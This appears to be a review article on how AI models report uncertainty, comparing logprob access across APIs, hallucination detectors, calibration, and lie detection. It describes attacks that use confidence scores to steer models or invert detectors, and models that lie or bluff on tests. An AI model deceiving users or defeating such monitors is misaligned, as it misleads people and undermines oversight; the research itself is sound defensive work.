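# Reporting AI model uncertainty: what it gives overseers and what it gives attackers

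## Uncertainty signals and who can see them

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are one signal of the model's uncertainty. Others include a statement such as "I am about 80% sure" and a refusal to answer. The question is which of these signals help an overseer more than an attacker.

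Overseers include the developer's own safety staff, businesses that have built products on the model, outside auditors and regulators. They look for hallucinations (plausible false statements made with confidence) and test whether a model is honest. They also check that the model behind an API, the interface through which software sends prompts and receives answers, is still the one they approved. Attackers want what the company keeps private, such as the model's parameters or the hidden instructions that precede a user's prompt. Some attempt membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to determine whether a given text or record was in its training data. Others try to copy the model's capabilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

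Overseers and attackers mostly have the same access, as ordinary API customers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, hope that users will demand more access to token probabilities, because outsiders can use them to notice when a provider changes a model. The same paper lists attacks that have used token probabilities to recover prompts and proprietary details of models.

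### From logits to probabilities

The raw score that a model gives to each possible next token is a logit. Take a multiple-choice question where the model can only answer A, B or C, and suppose that the three logits are 2, 1 and 0. (A real vocabulary runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.) A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

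pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The log probability, or logprob, of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. The logprobs of A, B and C are about -0.41, -1.41 and -2.41. A logprob of 0 would mean certainty, and a lower logprob means a less likely token.

The logprobs differ from one another by exactly 1, just as the logits did, because softmax followed by a logarithm subtracts the same number from every score. So a user who sees the logprob of every token knows the logits up to one shared constant.

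Entropy summarizes the whole distribution in one number, -Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. In the example it is 0.83 nats (the nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if A had all the probability and 1.10 if the three options were equally likely, so the model's entropy is closer to that of a random guess than to certainty.

Two API settings alter these numbers. Temperature divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the example probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Chauvin and colleagues define logprobs at a temperature of 1, so under their definition the setting changes what the model writes but not the logprobs. Logit bias lets the user raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Adding 2 to the logit of C raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.42. Developers use logit bias to ban a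 word or force a yes-or-no answer. But a user who can raise any token's logit and then read its logprob can also measure tokens that the API would not otherwise list, which is why providers restricted the combination in 2024.

### Doubt about the word and doubt about the fact

These signals describe uncertainty about the next token, but an overseer usually wants to know whether a claim is true. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might split its probability between replies that begin "Canberra", "The" and "It". Entropy is then high, even though every one of those replies may go on to name the right city. A model that has learned a common mistake might instead put 0.95 on "Sydney", which is a wrong answer with low entropy.

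*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for auditing language models, treats low token probabilities as a sign of higher hallucination risk. This is a reasonable alarm, but it will miss the Sydney case, and the paper itself holds that the problem with a hallucination is less the error than the lack of any signal that there might be one.

Longer answers bring a further complication. A common score for a whole answer is the mean of its logprobs:

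(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The mean logprob is -0.65, equivalent to a probability of 0.52 for each token, which doesn't look alarming. If the third token is the number in a drug dose, the average hides the uncertainty that matters most. Lucas and colleagues avoid this by displaying each token's probability.

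Reasoning models write out working before they answer, and the probability of an answer token is conditional on that working. A model may go back and forth between options for two thousand tokens, settle on one, and then give it a probability close to 1. That probability doesn't reflect the earlier uncertainty, which appears in the working.

Calibration and AUROC are the two standard measures of any uncertainty signal. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to a set of answers, about 80% of them are correct. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection. A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has perfect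 calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A model that reports 99% when right and 98% when wrong has an AUROC of 1, but its percentages would badly mislead anyone who took them at face value.

### From every logit to plain text

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes access to a model's probabilities by m, the number of top token probabilities that an API returns. At m = 0 the user gets only text, and when m equals the vocabulary size the user gets the probability of every token. This scale covers the forms of reporting taken directly from the softmax, but other forms compress the distribution or don't use it. The table lists the forms from most to least informative and shows what each would give a user in the A, B, C example.

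| Form of report | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| All logits | 2, 1 and 0 |
| Top-k logprobs (here k = 2) | A: -0.41, B: -1.41 |
| One score | A, with confidence 0.67 |
| Coarse band | A, "medium confidence" |
| Verbalised confidence | "A. I am about 80% sure." |
| Prediction set | A or B |
| Abstention | No answer, if the threshold is 0.7 |
| Plain text | "A", and perhaps "B" on another try |

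Most APIs that report probabilities return only top-k logprobs, the log probabilities of the k most likely tokens. These still give a little information about the unlisted tokens. An unlisted token cannot be more likely than the least likely listed one, and Chauvin and colleagues use that limit to fill the gaps in their own data. In the toy example, the reader can work out C's exact probability, the remaining 0.09, but in a real vocabulary the remainder is spread over all the unlisted tokens.

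Verbalised confidence, a level that the model states in words or as a number in its answer, is hard to place on the scale. The model generates "80%" the same way it generates any other text, and the figure need not match the underlying token probability of 0.67. Either could be the better guide to the truth, and finding out which requires testing both against known answers.

A prediction set is a list of answers built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, so a longer list means more uncertainty. The entry in the table assumes a target of 90% and treats the model's probabilities as accurate, so A and B are enough because their probabilities add up to 0.91. A careful builder would instead set the cut-off using questions with known answers. Abstention is a model's refusal to answer because its confidence is too low. It reveals very little, since with a threshold of 0.7 the user learns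 only that the confidence was below 0.7.

Researchers classify users by how much of a model they can see. Users with black-box access see only outputs, those with grey-box access also see the outputs' probabilities, and those with white-box access see the weights and internal activations. A developer has white-box access to its own models, and so does anyone who downloads a model with open weights. Ordinary customers of a closed model have grey-box access at best, though some auditors negotiate greater access.

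Being able to see a signal also doesn't mean being able to use it. Lucas and colleagues point out that an engineer can interpret raw logprobs in a terminal, but a compliance officer who must certify that a model does not invent medical claims cannot. A coarse uncertainty band could be more useful to that officer than the full set of logits, whereas an attacker with some programming skill would prefer the logits. This difference is the best reason to hope that some forms of reporting favour the overseer.

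### The price of a hidden probability

A provider that returns only text has put a price on its model's probabilities, and users who are willing to pay can still get at them. They send the same prompt N times and count how often each answer comes back. If the true probability is p, the standard error of the estimate, roughly its typical distance from the truth, is

√(p(1 - p) / N)

For p = 0.2, a standard error of 0.01 takes 1,600 samples, and halving it to 0.005 takes 6,400. One request that returns logprobs would do nearly as well. The result would not be exact because logprobs vary slightly between identical requests, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to other users' prompts in the same batch and to differences in hardware and software.

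Estimating the probability of a rare answer takes far more samples. If p is 0.001, the answer will appear once or twice on average in 1,600 samples, and there is a one-in-five chance that it never appears. Estimating p to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 samples.

The dollar cost of sampling depends mostly on how long the model reasons. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model, at $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI bills the hidden reasoning as output and says it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. At that price, 1,600 samples cost about $5 with 300 reasoning tokens per answer and $320 with 20,000.

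If a model's probabilities are withheld, an auditor who needs only one of them for one question can still estimate it by sampling the model repeatedly. Estimating the full distribution over 100,000 tokens this way isn't realistic, because most of them are much rarer than one in a thousand. So withholding probabilities probably hinders the more ambitious attacks more than it hinders simple checks. It also hinders overseers looking for rare behaviour, who often have the most important questions.

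Many APIs also discard unlikely tokens before choosing one, and paying for more samples cannot recover them. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p set to 0.9, the example keeps A and B at 0.73 and 0.27 and drops C. Users do not always control this setting, or even know it. One developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that some earlier OpenAI models rejected any top-p value except 0.98.

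For reasoning models, repeated sampling has one advantage over logprobs. The model reasons from scratch for each sample, so the count of how often each answer appears averages over many lines of reasoning, while a logprob on the final answer depends on only one. An overseer who wants to know how firmly a model holds a belief may well prefer the count.

### What the main APIs return

OpenAI still offers token log probabilities (logprobs), but hardly at all for its strongest models. *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's Responses API, describes an optional setting that returns the logprob of each token in the answer, along with alternative tokens and their logprobs. The setting works on older models that do not reason. A developer in the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirms that a request for 20 alternatives succeeds on GPT-4.1 nano.

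On reasoning models, access to logprobs depends on "reasoning effort", which controls how much work the model does before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 accept a request for logprobs only when the effort is "none", and the original GPT-5 models return an error at any effort. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* likewise says developers must remove the logprob settings from their requests if they choose any effort other than "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but GPT-6.1 Sol does not.

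GPT-6 Astra does not accept a reasoning effort of "none" either, and OpenAI states in its entry for 3 September 2026 that the model does not support logprobs. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, also reject an effort of "none", according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. Unless OpenAI has changed the rule for these two models, they do not return logprobs either.

Access to log probabilities may be more restricted in practice than the documentation suggests. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reproduces an error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which one developer describes as more or less expected across the GPT-5 series. Since OpenAI does not return the text of the reasoning either, an outside overseer of its best models can only sample the final text, at the prices above.

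In the comparison of APIs by Liu and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude returns no probabilities, though users have some control over decoding, the step that picks a token from the distribution. The same comparison lists Google's Gemini and OpenAI's older GPT-4 as returning the top 20 probabilities, and Microsoft's Azure, which resells OpenAI models, as returning the top five.

Google's position is less clear, because it documents logprobs but developers report unreliable access. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to use logprobs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on Google's Vertex AI cloud platform. In the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, one developer describes almost a year in which access came and went, sometimes through Vertex AI alone and sometimes through the standard Gemini API as well. Another reports, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions"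 API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that Google's newer interface lacks the logprob fields the previous one had. These are individual users' complaints, but they are consistent, and an auditor who planned a year of monitoring around Gemini's logprobs would be taking a risk.

The best evidence for xAI and DeepSeek dates from the second half of 2025, when Chauvin and colleagues tested both. All the xAI models then available returned eight logprobs per token, and DeepSeek's own service returned 20 for its V3.1 chat model. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so an attacker with enough hardware can read every logit, and restricting the API would protect little. Logprobs from the hosted version are still useful to an overseer, because testing a private copy cannot show what the company is actually serving.

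Chauvin and colleagues also made the broadest count, using OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to more than 60 providers. In late 2025 it listed 813 endpoints, each of which is one model served by one provider. The researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token back. Of these, 710 replied, and many of the failures were due to rate limits. When they repeated the request with logprobs switched on, 164 endpoints complied, or 23% of those they could reach. Azure and the hosting company Fireworks returned five logprobs, xAI eight, and every other provider 20. The 23% figure doesn't account for traffic. Several providers often host the same open-weight model, while a single closed endpoint may serve millions of people, so the share of answers that reach users with probabilities attached could be very different.

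## Detecting hallucinations from probabilities and repeated answers

Most endpoints return no logprobs, but the best-known hallucination detector can work without them. It asks a model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong. A user who saw only one of these answers would have had no reason to doubt it, but the disagreement among the three shows that the model was guessing.

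### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced this detector, semantic entropy, in a 2023 paper. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024), and their version is the usual baseline in later papers.

The method first samples ten answers to a question at a temperature of 1, changing only the random seed. It then groups the answers by meaning. A second language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) reads the answers in pairs and judges whether each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?", so they go into one group. Finally, the method applies the usual entropy formula to the groups instead of to tokens. In the simpler version, a group's probability is its share of the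 sampled answers.

Suppose the question is when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. Six of the ten answers give 1932 in various wordings, three give 1930 and one gives 1923. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if no two did. Grouping answers by meaning matters because the entropy over exact wordings would be 2.30 for ten differently worded answers, even if they all gave 1932.

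The other version weights each answer by its length-normalised probability, which is e raised to the power of the mean token logprob. Suppose this is 0.7 for each answer of 1932, 0.5 for each answer of 1930 and 0.3 for the single answer of 1923. The group totals are then 4.2, 1.5 and 0.3. Dividing by their sum, 6, gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The entropy falls to 0.75 nats because the most common answer also has the highest token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues concede that length normalisation has little theoretical justification, but they use it because long answers would otherwise look uncertain simply for being long.

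The method's weak point is how it groups answers. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method put these in separate groups because the full date implies the year but not the reverse. It therefore counted the difference as uncertainty, though hardly anyone would care about it.

### How well it works

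Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight chat models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on five question sets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school arithmetic. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld any supporting passages, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question they also drew one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which they treated as the model's real answer, and used GPT-4 to mark it against a reference. The detector was meant to assign higher entropy to wrong answers than to right ones.

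The version with token probabilities averaged an AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 pairs of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer. The version that only counts answers performed about as well as the one with probabilities. An AUROC of 0.79 means that the method rates a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about four times in five. That is good enough to decide which answers a person should check first, but not to certify the rest as correct.

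The counting version was the only option for GPT-4, whose API returned no probabilities at the time. The researchers had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 moderately notable people and extracted 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, they generated six questions that the claim might answer, collected three new answers to each question, and averaged the entropies. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But it required 18 new answers per claim, or roughly 130 per one-paragraph biography, plus the calls needed to group them.

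### Counts against probabilities

If counting answers works as well as reading probabilities, an overseer loses little when a provider withholds logprobs. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) examined this more closely, using five open models of up to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. It treated the probability version with 100 samples as the truth and compared the counting version with ten samples against it. The counting version was too low on average, because a sample of ten tends to miss the rarer meanings.

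A small sample of answers can miss some meanings, just as a few days of trapping can miss some of the species in a forest. McCabe and colleagues use a method ecologists developed for this problem. The more meanings that appear exactly once, the more have probably not appeared at all. In the bridge example, one of the ten answers (1923) appears only once, so the estimated coverage of the sample is 1 - 1/10 = 0.9. A standard correction that uses this figure raises the entropy estimate from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

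The underestimate mattered little for catching mistakes. With ten samples, the probability version is also too low, and McCabe and colleagues found it qualitatively similar to the counting version at flagging wrong answers. Their corrected counting version ranked above the probability version. Two estimates of the number of distinct meanings did better still, and only one of the more complicated methods matched them. Using probabilities did make the score less sensitive to very rare meanings in the sample.

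So semantic entropy isn't enough to justify giving overseers logprobs, though logprobs would save money here. At the GPT-6.1 Sol price given earlier, ten answers cost about 3 cents if each uses 300 reasoning tokens, but $2 if each uses 20,000, which is a lot to spend on checking one reply.

Several papers describe methods meant to reduce the number of samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) samples answers only until the entropy estimate is precise enough, so the number of answers can vary with the question. *SENECA* (2026) estimates the probability that the next answer will have a new meaning. It was clearly better than older estimators on simulated data. Its advantage was smaller on real model answers, where it ranked third and a method that estimates the number of meanings ranked first. According to the paper, no entropy estimator is best in every setting.

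*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (Joo, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one extra answer. It asks the question again with the reply already begun by a phrase such as "It must be", and checks whether the answer changes. On 1,000 questions, text-davinci-003, an old GPT-3 model, kept its answer 83% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. As a yes-or-no detector, this works out to an AUROC of about 0.75. That is a lot of signal for one more query, though it isn't directly comparable with 0.79 because the models and questions differ.

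### Other detectors and the access they need

Semantic entropy has cheaper rivals, and one that needs far more access. The table gives the usual requirements of each.

| Method | Access | Work for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Average logprob | Grey-box | One answer |
| Semantic entropy with probabilities | Grey-box | About ten answers, then grouping |
| Semantic entropy with counts | Black-box | About ten answers, then grouping |
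| Asking the model whether its answer is true | Grey-box, or black-box with repeated asking | About ten answers, then a question about them |
| Verbalised confidence | Black-box | One answer |
| Activation probe | White-box | One answer, after training on labelled examples |

Average logprob takes the least compute of these measures where an API offers it. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) compared it with statistics on how often the words of a question or answer appear in the model's training data. This was possible because the RedPajama models it used have public training data. Average logprob was the best single predictor of hallucination. On sets where half the answers were hallucinations, so that guessing would get 50%, a single cut-off correctly classified 76% of trivia answers, 70% of answers drawn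 from a passage and 64% of answers to real search queries. The last figure varied a good deal between runs.

Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a model could assess its own answers. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the model reads a list of its sampled answers, then its best answer, and then a question about whether the best answer is true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "true". This method reached an AUROC of 0.698 in their Nature study, even with up to 20 solved examples in the prompt. It seemed to improve with model size, so the result may understate how well it works with today's much larger models. Without access to GPT-4's probabilities, the researchers asked the question ten times and counted the replies of "yes", which makes the method black-box but adds sampling error.

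Verbalised confidence requires the least from the provider, but it depends most on how the model has learned to report its own confidence. The evidence below on confident errors gives reason to doubt that these reports are reliable.

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is wrong. It needs to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simple probe trained on 400 questions from each set. It scored 0.687 and did worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions.

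### Probes against output confidence

Later probes have done much better. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained theirs to spot invented names, dates and citations while a model writes. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label every such item in thousands of long answers. Their simpler design is a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, and the other adds small trainable components, called LoRA adapters, to the model's layers. This table gives the AUROC of each method for Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity and token entropy measure confidence using the token probabilities.

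| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Short trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes score highest in every column, and their lead is largest on long text, which is what people mainly use these models for. Neither the medical nor the mathematical questions were in the training data. Semantic entropy did no better than perplexity on long answers, even though it requires extra samples.

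By contrast, *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, April 2026) found that output confidence, the length-normalised probability of the answer, did better than linear probes on the larger models it tested. The study covered seven models from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Its abstract reports that confidence did better on every model above 410 million parameters, and the text counts six such models. The results table shows five, which are all the models with 410 million parameters or more, and the probe did better on the two smallest. The paper also gives the largest gap as 0.157 in the text but 0.101 in the table (0.761 for confidence against 0.660 for the probe, on Pythia-6.9B).

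The two results conflict less than they seem to. Roy and colleagues used only 500 short trivia questions, and their probes read the activations just before the answer and during its first few tokens. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 labelled responses and read the tokens of the doubtful item. Even so, on Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller of their two main models, token entropy scored 0.94 on short trivia and the linear probe scored 0.92. Output confidence seems hard to beat when a small model gives a short answer. Probes do better on long answers, probably because much of the entropy there comes from choices of wording unrelated to the facts.

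Unlike output confidence, probes can flag a possible hallucination before the model has written anything. Roy and colleagues found the probe's signal strongest at that point in some of their larger models, though the difference was statistically significant in only two of the seven. They also tried to correct wrong answers by pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found, but this fixed none of them.

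Even the best figures in the table come with many false alarms. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of genuine items, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the invented ones in long factual answers. In a report with 100 names and dates, ten of them invented, it would flag about seven of the invented ones and nine genuine ones. The labels are also imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50, and the labelling system found only 81% of planted errors.

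Overseers may be able to use probes without white-box access to the model they are checking. Obeso and colleagues also ran probes on text written by other models, and the AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. An outside overseer could therefore run a closed model's answers through an open model fitted with a probe, needing only text from the provider. It is unclear how well this would work on frontier models. Every probe in the study did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters. A small model can't easily detect a false claim if the relevant facts weren't in its training data.

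### Errors that repeat

Repeated answers reveal when a model is guessing, but they are much less useful when it makes the same mistake every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the extreme case of five samples that all give the same wrong answer. All five answers fall into a single group with a probability of 1, so the semantic entropy is 0, the same as it would be for a fact the model had learned well.

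In a milder case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time (there is one). Answers split between two meanings have an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, which is lower than the 0.90 in the bridge example, where most of the answers were right.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, which models tend to repeat confidently. With five samples per question, semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and its AUROC was only 0.58. Probes reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 on the same task. Lower temperatures make errors harder to detect from repeated answers because they make a model's answers more alike. *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty hallucinations at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

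Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to "confabulations", by which they mean wrong answers that change with the random seed. They do not claim to detect errors learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or cases where a model lies in pursuit of a reward.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for nearly the opposite kind of error, one that persists however the question is asked, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. To find these errors, Kim and colleagues put each question to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. They counted an error as recoverable if any version produced the right answer, and as admitted uncertainty if none did but the model expressed doubt at least once. They classed the rest as persistent confident errors.

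The paper reports the exercise's results with and without an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". The instruction cut persistent confident errors from 36% to 4% of all wrong answers and raised admitted uncertainty from 2% to 32%. This may be the paper's most practical finding. For most of the errors that no rewording could fix, the model would express doubt at some point if given the option.

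The remaining 4% are the dangerous cases, and seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 50.4% of them on average, compared with 30.8% of the cases where the model had admitted uncertainty. The detectors also gave their highest hallucination scores to admitted uncertainty, so a detector can do well on a benchmark by flagging answers whose uncertainty a user can already see. Some detectors must be far better than others, because the 50.4% average has a standard deviation of 33.5 points across the seven.

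The best signal depends on the kind of error. Kim and colleagues found that verbalised uncertainty was the best guide to admitted uncertainty but the worst to persistent confident errors, for which activations were the best uncertainty signal. Agreement between samples was most useful for correcting recoverable errors. These results are a problem for overseers without access to the model's internals, because the errors that leave no trace in the output are best detected from activations.

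### Calibration lost after pretraining

A base model, one that has only learned to predict text, tends to be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues explain why with a short argument. Pretraining minimises the average of -log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a piece of training text x. Take the set A of all responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. At s = 1, the slope of the loss has the size

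δ = |p̂(A) - p(A)|

where p̂(A) is the total probability the model gives to the set and p(A) is the set's true share of the text. If the model overrates or underrates these responses, δ is above zero, and a small change in s would lower the loss. Training that has settled into a minimum has already made any change so simple, so δ should be close to zero.

Calibration doesn't prevent errors. On the same analysis, a calibrated base model must get some arbitrary facts wrong, and its error rate on them is at least roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Calibration does make these errors easier to spot, because the model's probabilities are low where they occur.

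Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, optimises for other things, such as human ratings or success at tasks, and nothing in that process keeps δ small. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning and reports that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but calibration error by 13.1%. Adding the chat template, the fixed formatting that wraps each message when ordinary users talk to a chat product, brought the increase in calibration error to 15.8%.

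The loss of calibration also affects repeated answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that base models are calibrated when their answers are grouped by meaning, so an answer that makes up 70% of the samples is right about 70% of the time. This held even for models under a billion parameters. Post-training or reasoning before answering could break this calibration, and base models that reasoned first tended to be underconfident. The strongest commercial models have had extensive post-training and also reason, so their answer shares need to be checked before anyone treats them as probabilities.

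A detector can still work when a model is poorly calibrated. Semantic entropy reached 0.79 on the chat models in the Nature study, all of which had been through post-training. If answers given with 99% confidence are right 80% of the time and those given with 90% confidence are right half the time, an overseer can correct the figures with a table built from a few hundred marked answers. The corrections no longer apply once the provider updates the model, which is one more reason to watch for unannounced changes.

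### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers are also training models to bluff, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing. Suppose two models each know 70 answers out of 100 and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that admits ignorance scores 70, while the one that guesses scores about 76 and ranks higher, despite making about 24 false statements.

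A review of ten popular benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair, found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers against a rubric and can give partial credit for admitting ignorance.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and take away t/(1 - t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

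p - (1 - p) · t/(1 - t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 0.5 means losing 1 point for an error, and a threshold of 0.9 means losing 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 0.5 the guesser in the example would fall to about 52 points while the other model stayed at 70. The proposal is to build such penalties into the main benchmarks, on the view that a few extra hallucination tests won't change much while everything else pays for guessing.

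This account of the incentive is persuasive, but it doesn't show how much of current models' overconfidence the incentive explains. It would explain why models rarely say "I don't know" unless asked to, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. If developers adopted such scoring, abstention and verbalised confidence, which every customer can already see, would become more informative.

### What attackers do with confidence

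Confidence scores also help attackers search for inputs that make a model fail. An attacker who sees the scores can tell whether each small change to an input brought the failure closer, while one who sees only the answers learns nothing until an answer changes, so attacks that use scores generally need fewer queries. Withholding logprobs removes only the most precise form of this feedback. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) showed that attackers can instead use the confidence a model states in words. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) found that larger and more capable models tend to compare their own levels of confidence more accurately, which made them easier to attack in this way. Better verbalised confidence, which overseers have good reason to want, may therefore also help attackers.

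Attackers can also target the confidence signal itself. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered images so slightly that four models gave the same answers as before, yet the median AUROC of their confidence scores fell from between 0.72 and 0.83 to 0.09 or lower. At that level, wrong answers almost always score higher than correct ones, so a system that accepted confident answers and sent doubtful ones to a person would have tended to accept errors and send correct answers for review. The attack needed white-box access and, in its strongest form, knowledge of which answers were right, so open-weight models are at the most immediate risk. Scoring confidence with a separate model helped only while the attacker had no access to that model, so overseers have a reason to keep the details of their detectors private.

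## Testing honesty and measuring rare behaviour

The detectors in the previous section mostly look for signs of doubt, but a model that lies may have none. Suppose a shop's AI sales assistant has a fact sheet that lists a phone's battery life as four hours, but tells every customer that the battery lasts all day. Its answers would be consistent and confident, so those detectors would probably find nothing wrong. To catch this lie, an overseer has to compare the answer with what the model takes to be true.

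### Honesty and accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguish between what a model says, what it believes and what is true. A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth. It lies when it says something that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept it. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but inaccurate, while one that believes it is Canberra and says Sydney is lying. Because both give the same wrong answer, an overseer who checks answers only against the truth can't tell them apart. Such an overseer will also tend to rate a more knowledgeable model as more honest, a mistake that Ren and colleagues complain developers often make with benchmarks of truthfulness.

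So a test of honesty needs an estimate of B, which nobody can observe directly. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief. The conversation may clearly state the fact, as the phone's fact sheet does. The model may give a different answer once the pressure to lie is gone. Or the model may have done well in training that required the belief.

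### An early lie detector

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a lie detector that doesn't check the facts or look inside the model. It is based on the guess that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently. After a suspected lie, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in London", the detector asks an unrelated yes-or-no question. It then resets the conversation to just after the lie and asks another, until it has 48 answers. Twenty-four of the questions concern lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), ten are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 are ambiguous or meaningless, including one in an invented language.

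A logistic regression, a simple classifier, turns the answers into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)))

Here xᵢ is the answer to question i, and training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant b. The training examples were 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers from GPT-3.5, which the researchers instructed either to lie or to tell the truth. They used only questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly under an ordinary prompt, so that a wrong answer counted as a lie rather than a mistake.

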